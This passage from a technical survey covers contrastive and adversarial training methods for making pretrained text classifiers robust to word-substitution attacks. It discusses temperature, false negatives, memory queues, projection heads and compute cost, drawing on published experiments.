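Later work refines this account. *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) argues that temperature does not change the target that training converges to, but that a lower temperature lets training reach it with a smaller change in similarity. By the formula, for the partner to be 100 times as probable as some negative, its similarity must be higher by $\tau \ln 100$. This is 0.46 at τ = 0.1 but 2.3 at τ = 0.5, which is impossible because two cosines can differ by at most 2. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) replaces the fixed compromise temperature with one that adapts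 during training.

### The full objective

Pan and colleagues combine the contrastive loss with two classification losses:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\left(L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{adv}}\right) + \lambda L_{\text{ctr}}$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the cross-entropy on the clean texts, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the cross-entropy on their copies, and $L_{\text{ctr}}$ is the contrastive loss. The number λ sets their weights, which are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3 when λ = 0.3. At λ = 0, only adversarial training remains. At λ = 1, the output layer would not be trained, since the contrastive loss doesn't involve it.

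The clean term fits the labels on the kind of text the classifier will be used on. Without it, the only labelled inputs in training would be perturbed ones. The adversarial term trains the classifier to give the right label at the nearby point where its loss is highest. The contrastive term can't do this because it uses no labels. If an unfavourable film review's representation lies among those of favourable reviews, the contrastive term will keep the representation of its perturbed copy there too.

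The contrastive term penalizes drift, which cross-entropy does not, but only relative to the negatives. If every negative is much farther from the anchor than the copy is, the loss is close to zero at a low temperature, even if the copy is some distance away. This may help explain why the contrastive stage used by Meng and colleagues did not bring copies closer to their originals on most datasets when adversarial training followed it.

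The balance between the terms depends on the temperature as well as on λ. The gradient that pushes a single negative away is at most $1/\tau$, which is 10 at τ = 0.1 and 2 at τ = 0.5. Lowering τ can therefore make the contrastive term much stronger on hard cases even when λ stays the same, so it makes sense to tune the two together. Qiu and colleagues use no λ and add the contrastive loss directly to the classification loss.

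### When a negative has the same label

For each text, InfoNCE treats everything else in the batch except that text's own copy as a negative. In a batch of 32 film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable, each review shares its label with 15 others. Counting the adversarial copies, 30 of a review's 62 negatives are false negatives, meaning that they have the same label as the review. Cross-entropy trains the classifier to put the review and its false negatives on the same side of a boundary, while the contrastive term pushes them apart.

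The conflict gets worse as the classifier improves, because the contrastive term pushes same-label reviews apart more strongly as they become more similar. Suppose the classifier has brought reviews with the same label to a similarity of 0.7 and left reviews with different labels at 0.1. The 30 same-label negatives receive 99.7% of the total push at τ = 0.1 and 76% at τ = 0.5.

The problem of negatives sharing the anchor's label almost disappears when there are many classes. CLINC, one of the datasets in Pan and colleagues' experiments, contains short requests to a digital assistant in 150 classes. In a random batch of 32, an anchor has on average 0.4 such negatives, and about four in five anchors have none.

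Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, turned this into a theorem. They compared a standard contrastive loss with one that leaves examples of the anchor's class out of the denominator. For $C$ classes of equal size, the two losses can differ by at most

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

This is 2.13 for two classes and 0.05 for 150. The $e^2$ is the ratio of the two exponentials in the worst case, where every same-class example has a cosine of 1 and every other example has a cosine of −1.

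The theorem applies to a loss with no temperature, but the text papers use low temperatures. At τ = 0.1, the worst-case ratio becomes $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, and the limit for 150 classes rises to about 15. That is well above the loss from random guessing, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. If all the negatives were equally similar to the anchor, the gap would be only 0.69 for two classes and 0.007 for 150, whatever the temperature. Real batches fall between these two cases, and a low temperature moves them towards the worst case.

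The same group later trained the competing losses side by side. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained image networks from scratch with batches of 1,024, then fitted a simple classifier to the finished vectors. Its accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Image set | Classes | Ordinary contrastive loss | Same-class negatives removed | Same-class examples as positives | Cross-entropy |
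|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.2 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 65.7 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 65.3 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 74.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 48.7 | 52.6 |

Removing same-class negatives helped on all four datasets and cut the errors on CIFAR-10 by about 40%. The gain was smallest with 200 classes, as the theory would suggest, but the largest gain in points came on a dataset with 100 classes, so the number of classes isn't the only factor. Batch size also matters, because with batches of 1,024 even an anchor from one of 100 classes has about 20 negatives of its own class. The networks also started from random weights and, in the ordinary contrastive case, had no labels to keep examples of the same class together. Same-class negatives should do less harm to a pretrained encoder that is also learning from labels.

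The conflict may also be milder than the count of 30 in 62 suggests, because a two-class output layer depends on only one direction in the space of *h*. In BERT's smaller version, *h* has 768 dimensions, so reviews can spread out along the other 767 without changing their labels. Luthra and colleagues prove something close to this in their first paper. Their bound on the classification error depends mainly on how much each class varies along the lines joining the class centres, and variation in other directions matters less as the number of labelled examples grows. The projection head may also absorb some of the spreading before it reaches *h*.

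Pan and colleagues' results fit the idea that the contrastive term helps more when there are more classes. Adding it to adversarial training raised RoBERTa-Large's average by 0.5 points on GLUE, where tasks have two or three classes, and by 1.3 points on the hardest test queries from three intent datasets with 64 to 150 classes. The starting averages were almost equal, at 88.9 and 88.8. But this is weak evidence, because the intent datasets also have shorter texts and mostly less training data, and they didn't try removing same-label negatives.

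### Using labels to choose negatives

A fine-tuning set comes with labels, so the simplest remedy is to use them. In CARL, Qiu and colleagues draw an anchor's negatives only from other classes. Write $o$ for the vector of an original text, $a$ for the vector of its adversarial copy, and $o^-_1, \dots, o^-_K$ for the original vectors of $K$ texts with different labels. One half of the loss takes the copy as its anchor:

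$$L^a = -\log \frac{\exp(a \cdot o/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(a \cdot o^-_j/\tau)}$$

The other half swaps the roles, with the original as the anchor, the copy as the partner, and the adversarial vectors of the other texts as negatives.

The printed denominator leaves out the partner. In the earlier example at τ = 0.1, this changes the loss from 0.009 to −4.7, and the pull on the partner stays at $1/\tau$ however similar the pair already is. Both papers by Luthra and colleagues use a "decoupled" loss that deliberately omits the partner from the denominator, but their similarity measure is cosine, which has a maximum of 1. Because CARL uses the dot product, which has no maximum, the network could keep lowering the printed loss by making its vectors longer. An implementation should include the partner in the denominator or scale all the vectors to length 1.

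CARL also never compares an original with another original, or a copy with another copy. A network could therefore satisfy the loss by keeping all the originals in one region and all the copies in another, as long as each vector was closer to its partner than to any other vector in the opposite region. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes this kind of separation in models that match images with captions, and finds it at low temperatures. Qiu and colleagues' measurements suggest that CARL largely avoids it. On AG's News, the average distance between a text and its adversarial version was 8.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.5 after FreeLB and 5.3 after CARL. Adversarial training accounts for most of the reduction, but the contrastive loss adds to it.

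CARL never directly pulls texts of the same class together, and in theory it doesn't need to. Luthra and colleagues show that when a loss uses cosine similarity and only other-class negatives, the best possible arrangement puts every example of a class at a single point, with the class centres equally far apart. The texts of a class all have the same negatives, so the same position is best for all of them. Actual training doesn't reach this arrangement. In the table above, treating same-class examples as positives gave better results on all four image sets than only removing them from the negatives.

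Qiu and colleagues compared CARL with FreeLB, which has no contrastive loss, so their gains can't show how much the choice of negatives contributed.

### Same-label texts as positives

Supervised contrastive learning goes a step further and makes every text with the anchor's label a positive. Gunel, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning*, brought it to the fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large. If $n_i$ texts in the batch have the anchor's label, including the anchor, the loss is

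$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{n_i - 1} \sum_{\substack{j \neq i \\ y_j = y_i}} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

The denominator still contains all the other texts, including those with the anchor's label, so greater similarity to one positive lowers the probability of the others. The gradient on positive $j$ is $(P_{ij} - \frac{1}{n_i - 1})/\tau$. In a balanced two-class batch of 16, each anchor has seven positives. The loss pulls a positive closer when its probability is below one seventh and pushes it away when it is above. The loss can't fall below $\log 7 \approx 1.95$, its value when each positive has probability one seventh and the negatives have zero.

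This loss helped most when labels were scarce. With 20 labelled examples, Gunel and colleagues gained up to 10.7 points over cross-entropy alone. Across their experiments, the best models overwhelmingly used τ = 0.3 and gave the contrastive loss a weight of 0.9, far more than the 0.1 to 0.5 that Pan and colleagues tried. A heavy weight is less risky when the contrastive loss groups texts by the same labels the classifier is trained to predict.

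Gunel and colleagues made no adversarial copies, so their method doesn't explicitly teach the network to ignore small edits. Each anchor also needs another text in the batch with the same label. With 150 classes and batches of 16, about nine anchors in ten would have none, and the formula would divide by zero. Ordinary InfoNCE, by contrast, is weakest when there are few classes.

Adding adversarial copies removes that difficulty, because a text's own copy is always available as a positive. In the balanced batch of 32 film reviews, each anchor would have 31 positives, namely its own copy and the 30 vectors that InfoNCE would wrongly count as negatives. The remaining 32 vectors are true negatives. Two groups have published methods of this kind under the name ASCL. The method in *ASCL* (Shi, Li and Zeng, 2022) was designed as a defence against word-substitution attacks. The other paper, *Adversarial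 Supervised Contrastive Learning*, argues that features learned by contrastive pretraining without labels are barely robust to attack and may not separate the classes well. Its method makes some copies by raising the contrastive loss and others by raising the cross-entropy.

Grouping by label has a drawback when some classes are rare. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) shows that, if the rare classes make up less than a certain share of the data, the arrangement that minimizes the loss can put all of them at the same point. A moderation system with two rare categories, such as threats and fraud, might then be unable to tell them apart. Balancing the classes within each batch is an obvious precaution.

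### Finding false negatives without labels

In training stages without labels, the program has to guess which negatives are false. *RzenEmbed* (2025), which describes a model for searching text and images, compares each negative with the anchor's partner and drops the negative from the denominator if their similarity is above a set threshold. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) applies its own false-negative removal to two earlier methods for training on adversarial images, including that of Kim and colleagues. Its findings are also evidence against the idea that contrastive learning makes a network robust without adversarial copies.

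A similarity threshold can remove useful negatives along with the false ones. For example, the encoder may give very similar embeddings to two reviews that differ only in the word "not", and the threshold could then remove a pair that is especially important to separate.

Another approach changes the batches instead of the loss. *Learning from Failures* (2026) uses a collection of image datasets, one of which has only two classes. Batches from that dataset alone would contain many false negatives, so the method merges it with three others before drawing batches. A classifier fine-tuned only on film reviews has no other datasets to merge, but the method could help a model that learns several tasks at once.

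### Memory banks and queues

A larger pool is more likely to contain hard negatives. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) reports that results generally improve with batch size, though large batches and narrow subjects also make false negatives likely. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that the similarities between negative pairs vary more as batches get smaller, and suggests that this contributes to the weaker results of small batches. However, a graphics card's memory limits the batch size, and fine-tuning batches are often as small as 16 or 32 texts. The methods in two of the text papers therefore store and reuse vectors from earlier batches.

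Qiu and colleagues keep two memory banks, one for original vectors and one for adversarial vectors, with a slot in each for every training text. For each anchor they draw 16,000 negatives from the banks, or 20,000 on the Yelp reviews. When text $i$ comes up in training, its slot changes to

$$B[i] \leftarrow M \cdot B[i] + (1 - M) \cdot R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the new vector and $M$ is 0.5, so that half the old entry remains. Early in fine-tuning the vectors are too unstable to be worth storing. CARL therefore trains with the classification loss alone for roughly two to four passes through the data, runs every text through the network to fill the banks, and only then turns on the contrastive loss.

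The drawback is that stored vectors become outdated, because the program refreshes each slot only once per pass. On AG's News, where Qiu and colleagues used 60,000 texts and batches of 16, a slot can be up to 3,750 updates old, and half of its content is older still.

Meng and colleagues use a queue instead. It holds only the most recent vectors, and as each new batch goes in, the oldest one drops out. To keep the stored vectors comparable, they come from a second copy of the encoder, which follows the first one slowly:

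$$\theta_k \leftarrow m \, \theta_k + (1 - m) \, \theta_q$$

Here $\theta_q$ are the parameters of the main encoder, $\theta_k$ are the parameters of the slow encoder, and $m$ is the share of its old parameters that the slow encoder keeps at each update. The slow encoder's output changes only gradually, so vectors from different batches can still be compared.

They tested four queue sizes on AG's News and measured how often the Geometry Attack could flip a correct label after the model had gone on to ordinary fine-tuning:

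| Queue size | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No contrastive stage | 86.2 |
| 8,192 | 77.8 |
| 16,384 | 76.9 |
| 32,768 | 76.5 |
| 65,536 | 76.7 |

The smallest queue gives most of the benefit, and quadrupling it adds only 1.3 points. Meng and colleagues attribute the slight worsening at 65,536 to stale vectors. With batches of 1,024, the oldest vector in that queue would be 64 updates old. But the difference is only 0.2 points on about 7,000 attacked texts. Chance could easily produce it, so the results show only that the benefit levels off.

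AG's News has four classes, so roughly a quarter of the vectors in the queue have the anchor's label. The contrastive stage uses no labels, so it can't exclude these vectors from the negatives, but it still made the model harder to attack. Running this stage before fine-tuning probably helps, because the two losses never conflict in the same update and the classifier can regroup the texts by class afterwards.

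### Negatives that change the meaning

All the methods so far teach the network to ignore small edits to a text, but some small edits change the correct label. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CLINE*, give the example of a "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller", which BERT correctly labels negative. Changing "unsatisfying" to "satisfying" makes the correct label positive, but BERT still predicts negative.

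Adversarial training can make this fault worse. Wang and colleagues tested models on word-substituted texts that keep their labels and on "contrast sets", texts that people had edited slightly to change the label. Adversarial training with FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy on word-substituted IMDB reviews from 88.7% to 91.9% but lowered its accuracy on the contrast set from 89.8% to 87.7%. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.1% on the word-substituted texts and fell from 73.0% to 71.4% on the contrast set. RoBERTa showed the same pattern, with losses of about half a point. The losses are smaller than the gains, but they don't show up in tests that use only label-preserving edits.

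Ordinary negatives do little to correct this. Another review in the batch usually differs in its subject and most of its words, so the network can tell the two apart without noticing a single "not". CLINE supplies a negative that is almost identical to the anchor. For each text it makes two altered versions:

- One replaces about 40% of the tokens, using synonyms, more general words or other forms of the same word. This version is the positive.
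- The other replaces about 20% of the tokens with antonyms or random words. This version is the negative.

The contrastive loss then has a single negative per anchor and no temperature:

$$L_{\text{cts}} = -\log \frac{\exp(h \cdot h_{\text{syn}})}{\exp(h \cdot h_{\text{syn}}) + \exp(h \cdot h_{\text{ant}})}$$

This loss depends only on the difference between the two dot products. It is small when the text is much closer to its synonym version than to its antonym version. The model is trained at the same time to predict hidden words, as in BERT's original training, and to detect which tokens the program replaced. The replacements come from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, so the method needs no labels. But it needs another 30,000 steps of pretraining on books and Wikipedia before fine-tuning.

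CLINE scored 0.8 to 3.3 points higher than RoBERTa on four contrast sets. The gains are larger under a stricter measure, which requires the right answer on both the original and its edited version. On PERSPECTRUM, where the task is to judge whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, RoBERTa scored 65.0% on this measure and CLINE scored 72.2%. Wang and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by its result on the contrast set itself, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

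The specially built negatives in *CLINE*, rather than the extra pretraining, probably account for most of the gains. When random texts replaced these negatives in an experiment, the strict score on PERSPECTRUM fell back to 65.9%. On the question-answering set BoolQ, it fell from 47.8% to 44.5%, close to RoBERTa's 43.9%.

The representations look worse in another test. Wang and colleagues took 9,626 film-review sentences, replaced one word in each with a synonym and then with an antonym, and checked which version the encoder placed closer to the original. Guessing would be right half the time. Judged by the [CLS] vector, BERT placed the synonym version closer in 42.4% of cases, a CLINE model built on BERT in 58.0%, and one built on RoBERTa in only 42.1%. Yet the classification gains come from a RoBERTa-based CLINE model, so either fine-tuning must account for part of them or the classifier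 must be using differences that cosine similarity doesn't reveal.

InfoNCE could also use a meaning-changed version of the text as an extra negative, with the adversarial copy as the positive. At a low temperature, the loss would mostly push the anchor away from the meaning-changed version, because it would usually be the closest negative. This could help with film reviews, where an antonym can easily reverse the label. For a topic classifier, however, the antonym version would be another false negative, because a news item about rising profits still belongs under business when the profits fall.

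## What the projection head does

The projection head, which turns *h* into *z*, is not part of the finished classifier, but during training it determines how much the contrastive loss affects the encoder.

### The heads in the text papers

The head that Pan and colleagues use has two layers, with a ReLU between them that sets negative numbers to zero:

$$z = W_2 \, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h)$$

$W_1$ keeps the number of dimensions the same and $W_2$ reduces it to 300. In BERT-Large, where *h* has 1,024 dimensions, the head adds about 1.4 million parameters, or 0.4% of the model. In SCAT, Wu and Yeung also use a two-layer head, but its output has 128 dimensions. Meng and colleagues use a head of the same depth, which they describe as having one hidden layer, with a sigmoid instead of a ReLU. They define a second head, presumably for the slow encoder, but their printed formula passes both encoders'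 vectors through the first head.

CARL has no projection head. Qiu and colleagues list 11,685,122 parameters for it, the same number as for plain ALBERT, whereas a head like the one Pan and colleagues use would have added about 820,000. CARL's contrastive loss therefore operates on the same vectors that the classifier takes as input.

Where there is a head, it sits beside the output layer, not beneath it. Both take *h* as input. In joint training, the cross-entropy gradient reaches *h* through the output layer, the contrastive gradient reaches it through the head, and the two add up. By the chain rule, the contrastive part is

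$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = J^\top \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}, \qquad J = W_2 D W_1$$

$J$ describes how *z* changes with small changes in *h*. $D$ is a diagonal matrix. With a ReLU, its diagonal entries are 1 for hidden units with positive input and 0 for the rest. With a sigmoid, they are the sigmoid's slopes, which are at most 0.25 and close to zero for units with large positive or negative inputs.

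$J$ has one row for each number in *z*. With 300 rows and 1,024 columns, there are at least 724 independent directions in which a small change to *h* leaves *z* unchanged. In SCAT there are at least 640 out of 768. The gradient of the contrastive loss with respect to *h* has no component along these directions, but an update to the encoder's shared parameters can still move *h* along them. The directions vary from point to point because the $J$ of a ReLU or sigmoid head does.

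All three groups drop the head before prediction, so it adds no computation at that stage. Pan and colleagues can remove it without affecting their classifier, which already takes *h* as input during training. Meng and colleagues remove the head between the contrastive stage and fine-tuning. Wu and Yeung also freeze the encoder after the contrastive stage, so their one-layer classifier uses *h* unchanged.

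### The case for a head

Researchers add a projection head because the contrastive loss can remove information that a later task needs. Meng and colleagues give this reason and cite SimCLR for it. In SimCLR, Chen and colleagues trained an image network with a nonlinear head, a linear head or no head, then measured how accurately a simple classifier could label images from *h*. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the nonlinear head gave about 3 points more accuracy than the linear one and over 10 points more than no head. The size of *z* made little difference. With the nonlinear head, the classifier was also more than 10 points more accurate using *h* than using *z*.

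They then trained small networks to work out from *h* or *z* how an image had been altered. The accuracy, in per cent, was:

| What the network had to detect | Guessing | From *h* | From *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
| Angle of rotation | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Added noise | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| An edge-detecting filter | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

Both vectors had 2,048 numbers in this test, so *z* did not lose the information by being smaller. Training with the contrastive loss pushes *z* to be the same for every version of an image, and the head can achieve this by discarding information about the rotation or noise that is present in the encoder's output.

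*Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) found the same advantage for nonlinear heads on four image datasets. It also found that features trained without a head formed tight clusters, while those trained with a nonlinear head spread over the whole space.

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, put the argument in terms of mutual information. Written $I(A;B)$, this is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If $Y$ is the label of the later task and $H(h)$ is the total information in *h*, they prove that

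$$I(Y;h) \le I(Y;z) + H(h) - I(h;z)$$

The last two terms together are the information in *h* that the head discards. So *h* can be more informative about the label than *z*, but by at most that amount. Without a head, *z* and *h* are identical, so the difference is zero.

Their lower bound is more useful for designing a head. With $R$ for the contrastive target, meaning which versions belong together, it is

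$$I(Y;h) \ge I(h;R) - I(h;z) + I(R;Y)$$

In their model, $R$ depends on *h* only through *z*, so the first term can't exceed the second. At best the two cancel, when *z* contains only what the matching task needs, which is the bottleneck the title refers to. Without a head, $I(h;z)$ is as large as it can be and the guarantee is at its weakest, though a weak guarantee doesn't prove the representation is bad.

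Mutual information is hard to compute for large vectors, so Ouyang and colleagues tested the theory with approximations. Across SimCLR heads of different depths and widths, the estimated bounds rose and fell with accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Heads modified to pass on less information also gave better accuracy, though all of these experiments used images.

Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, reaches a similar conclusion from geometry. For a linear head with matrix $W$, and leaving aside the scaling to length 1, the similarity of two outputs is

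$$z_i \cdot z_j = h_i^\top (W^\top W) h_j$$

Training the head therefore means learning a new measure of similarity between the *h* vectors, which can give some directions zero weight. With a nonlinear head, this measure can vary across the space of *h* vectors. Chaudhry gives the example of a program that must tell cat breeds apart by coat colour. Without a head, contrastive training on recoloured photographs would require the encoder itself to become insensitive to colour.

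### How much of this carries over to text

SimCLR uses no labels, so only the contrastive loss shapes *h*. In the joint fine-tuning of Pan and colleagues, the classification loss would rise if the contrastive loss began to remove information the label depends on, and training would counteract the removal, so a head should matter less there. The contrastive stages of Meng and colleagues and of SCAT are closer to the image experiments, since they use no labels.

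The information that could be lost also differs between images and text. Recolouring an image removes colour, which a later task may well need. An adversarial copy of a news item differs from the original mainly in its choice of near-synonyms. A topic classifier doesn't need that distinction, and a defence against rewording is supposed to make the encoder discard it. The stronger argument for a head in text classification is probably that it can absorb some of the contrastive loss's push between texts with the same label.

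Training the same text classifier with and without a projection head would directly test the head's effect, but neither Pan and colleagues nor Wu and Yeung did this. Pan and colleagues' ablations remove the contrastive loss or change the perturbation and its norm, but always keep the head. A comparison with CARL can't isolate the head's effect either, because CARL also differs in its encoder, its negatives and how it makes copies.

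Work on neighbouring methods leans towards keeping the head:

- *Label Anchored Contrastive Learning for Language Understanding* (2022) is the closest in its task. It fine-tunes BERT with labels and contrastive losses, but its ablation concerns accuracy on ordinary text. Removing the head clearly lowered the results on three GLUE tasks. Adding a head to BERT without a contrastive loss did essentially nothing, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the benefit.
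- *Exploring the Impact of Negative Samples of Contrastive Learning* (2022) is the closest in its training copies, which it makes with FGSM and dropout. It trains sentence embeddings, not classifiers. Removing the projection layers made the embeddings worse, and the best design had one projection layer followed by a two-layer network called a predictor.
- *Self-Guided Contrastive Learning for BERT Sentence Representations* (2021) also found that the head made a significant difference, in tests of how well embeddings capture similarity of meaning.

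*SimCLF* (2022) found the opposite. It trains a BERT-based encoder to match functions in compiled programs, and adding a head made the matching considerably worse. The proposed explanation is that BERT encodes its input so well that contrastive training loses little information, so a head isn't needed to preserve it. That would explain why the head didn't help, but not why it made the matching worse.

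These four comparisons support using a projection head when the goal is ordinary accuracy or good embeddings. None of them measured accuracy under a word-substitution attack, so they don't show how a head affects a defence against one.

### Close in z, far apart in h

The SimCLR table can also be read as a warning that contrastive training may not make *h* invariant. A small network using *h* detected whether an image had noise in it with 99.5% accuracy, even though training had rewarded matching noisy and clean versions. Most of the invariance was in *z*, which is not used after training. The difference in *h* may be too small to change a label, but the contrastive loss does not guarantee that.

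Suppose *h* has just two numbers. The first reflects a film's genre and the second how much the reviewer liked it. The head keeps only the first, so $z = h_1$, and the classifier looks only at the second, calling a review favourable when $h_2$ is positive. The batch contains a favourable review of a comedy, an unfavourable review of a war film and an attacked copy of each:

| Text | *h* | *z* | Predicted label |
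|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy, original | (1, 2) | 1 | favourable |
| Comedy, attacked | (1, −2) | 1 | unfavourable |
| War film, original | (−1, −2) | −1 | unfavourable |
| War film, attacked | (−1, 2) | −1 | favourable |

The cosine similarity of two single-number vectors is 1 if their signs match and −1 if they differ. Each text has a similarity of 1 to its partner and −1 to both negatives. At τ = 0.1 the loss is $\log(1 + 2e^{-20})$, or about four billionths, so training has almost nothing left to correct, even though the attack has flipped both labels.

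Without the head, the same loss would reflect the problem in *h*, where the original comedy review has a cosine of −0.6 with its attacked copy and 0.6 with the attacked war review. The comedy review's loss would be 12.0, and the gradient would pull the review and its copy together along the second coordinate. With the head, $J = (1, 0)$, so that part of the gradient is exactly zero.

Two texts with nearly the same *h* must have nearly the same *z*, because a head with finite weights can stretch distances only by a limited factor. However, some different *h* vectors must also share a *z*, because no continuous function can map every possible list of 768 numbers to its own list of 128. This may matter less in practice if the vectors of real texts occupy a small enough part of the space.

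The example is extreme, and a new head with random weights would mix both coordinates into *z*. Training could still move a real head toward ignoring the second coordinate, since that is one way to lower the loss without changing the encoder. Chaudhry's theory assumes that the head adapts faster than the encoder.

How much the gap matters depends on the rest of the training. Pan and colleagues also apply cross-entropy to the copies. If the output layer's rows were (0, 1) and (0, −1), the attacked comedy review would have a classification loss of 4.02, compared with 0.02 for the original, and that loss acts directly on *h*. Meng and colleagues use no such loss in their contrastive stage. Their Geometry Attack chooses a replacement by how far it moves *z*, so a word swap that changed only $h_2$ would score zero. SCAT ranks words by a gradient that also passes through the head, so it would give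 no priority to a word that affected only $h_2$.

Some of the invariance does reach the encoder. Meng and colleagues report that, on AG's News, the contrastive stage followed by ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average distance between a text's *h* and that of its attacked version from 2.4 to 1.8. SCAT is a better test because its encoder is frozen. A one-layer classifier on *h* still correctly labelled 45.1% of AG's News texts after TextFooler, compared with 38.1% when the contrastive stage had used only random alterations. Neither experiment shows whether training without a head would have done better.

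However, theoretical work suggests that discarding the head may help in some settings. Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, argue that the layers below a head weight features more evenly and are less specialised to the training task. They find that this can improve robustness in supervised contrastive learning.

Even when a text and its perturbed version are close in *h*, the classifier can label them differently, because the label depends on which side of the class boundary a vector falls, not on how far it has moved. Qiu and colleagues' second method, which reconstructs the original words from the perturbed text's vectors, kept pairs slightly closer together than CARL did but lost more accuracy under attack.

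### CDAE, which keeps the small network

One way to close the gap between *z* and *h* is to use *z* for later tasks. *CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a frozen BERT. It averages BERT's token vectors into one 768-dimensional vector and trains a small network on top, with layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. The 128-dimensional output is the final representation, so there is no separate *h* that could lack the invariance.

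But the contrastive loss then acts directly on the representation the classifier uses. In the film example, a classifier reading *z* would be immune to the attack but unable to tell a favourable review from an unfavourable one. CDAE counters this with a decoder that has to rebuild BERT's vector for the clean sentence from the 128 numbers in *z*, both when *z* comes from the clean sentence and when it comes from an altered version. If *z* kept only the genre, the decoder would rebuild the vector poorly. The reconstruction loss trains both the decoder and the small network, while InfoNCE, with τ = 0.07, trains only the small network.

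The alterations are random, not adversarial. In each training sentence, the program replaces 70% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with WordNet synonyms, deletes them or masks them. Heydari and colleagues then altered 3,000 test sentences and measured two things: the cosine between the original and altered versions, and how often the altered sentence's nearest neighbour among all the originals was the right one. SimCSE, an encoder trained contrastively to produce sentence embeddings, was the strongest competitor overall. With 90% of the content words changed, the results were:

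| Change | Cosine, CDAE | Cosine, SimCSE | Right neighbour, CDAE (%) | Right neighbour, SimCSE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.85 | 0.81 | 91 | 84 |
| Masking | 0.77 | 0.71 | 66 | 16 |
| Deletion | 0.73 | 0.67 | 47 | 13 |

The neighbour test is the better measure, because cosines from different spaces aren't directly comparable. If all the sentences in a space are close together, their cosines are high everywhere. However, CDAE had an advantage in both tests because it was trained on these same kinds of change and on sentences from the same collection, SNLI.

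The large gaps also appear at perturbation strengths that matter little for defence. Word-substitution attacks aim to leave most of a text unchanged, and every model tested found the right neighbour almost every time when up to 30% of the content words were replaced by synonyms. Deleting 90% of the content words often removes the meaning too, and a sentiment classifier shouldn't treat a review as unchanged if the word "terrible" has been deleted.

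Heydari and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the 128 numbers or run an attack, and they leave open the effect on later tasks. They also didn't test the two losses separately, so it isn't clear how much the decoder contributes. Because BERT is frozen, if it gives an attacked favourable review the same vector as a genuine unfavourable one, no network on top can separate them.

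## Running the training and spotting failure

One training step combines the adversarial copy, the projection head and the three losses. With $V$ for the embedding matrix and $W$ for the output layer, the step that Pan and colleagues describe runs as follows:

```
for each batch of texts with labels y:
    h     = encoder(texts, V)                # clean forward pass
    L_cln = cross_entropy(W·h, y)
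    g     = gradient of L_cln for V          # backward pass
    r     = ε · sign(g)
    h_adv = encoder(texts, V + r)            # perturbed forward pass
    L_adv = cross_entropy(W·h_adv, y)
    z, z_adv = head(h), head(h_adv)
    L_ctr = InfoNCE(z, z_adv, τ)
    L     = (1−λ)/2 · (L_cln + L_adv) + λ · L_ctr
    send L back through both forward passes  # two more backward passes
    update the encoder, W and the head       # starting from V, not V + r
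```

Plain fine-tuning needs one forward and one backward pass. Adversarial training without a contrastive loss needs two of each, because the backward pass that computes *g* can also compute the clean loss's gradients for the other parameters. The contrastive loss adds a third backward pass. Its gradient for a clean text depends on the perturbed vectors, which don't exist yet when the program computes *g*, so the program has to keep the clean forward pass in memory and run a second backward pass through it.

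A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass. If a forward pass takes one unit, a plain fine-tuning step takes three and the full method's step takes eight. Computing only *g* in the first backward pass, and the other gradients later, saves about one unit, so the full method then takes roughly 2.3 times as much computation as plain fine-tuning.

*AutoTail-BSFGM* (2026), which fine-tunes encoders to classify Chinese scholarly texts, perturbs embeddings in a single step because stronger methods can lengthen training and add more settings to tune.

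### Published settings

| | Pan and colleagues | CARL | SCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large | ALBERT | BERT, or a network trained from scratch |
| Batch size | 16 or 32 | 16 or 32 | 32 |
| Perturbation | ε of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.005 or 0.02 | 2 or 3 steps of 0.01 to 0.1 | 30% of words |
| Temperature τ | 0.05 to 0.1, in steps of 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Weight of the contrastive loss | λ of 0.1 to 0.5, in steps of 0.1 | 1 | the only kind of loss in its stage |
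| Start of the contrastive loss | first step | after 5,625 to 7,750 steps | first step |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Hardware | one V100 with 32 GB | two P40s, 2 to 10 hours | one RTX 3090, about six days |

Pan and colleagues searched 120 combinations of ε, τ and λ for each task. Few users would have enough compute to do that on a large dataset. Their values of τ differ by a factor of two and their values of ε by a factor of 200, so a smaller search should probably start with ε.

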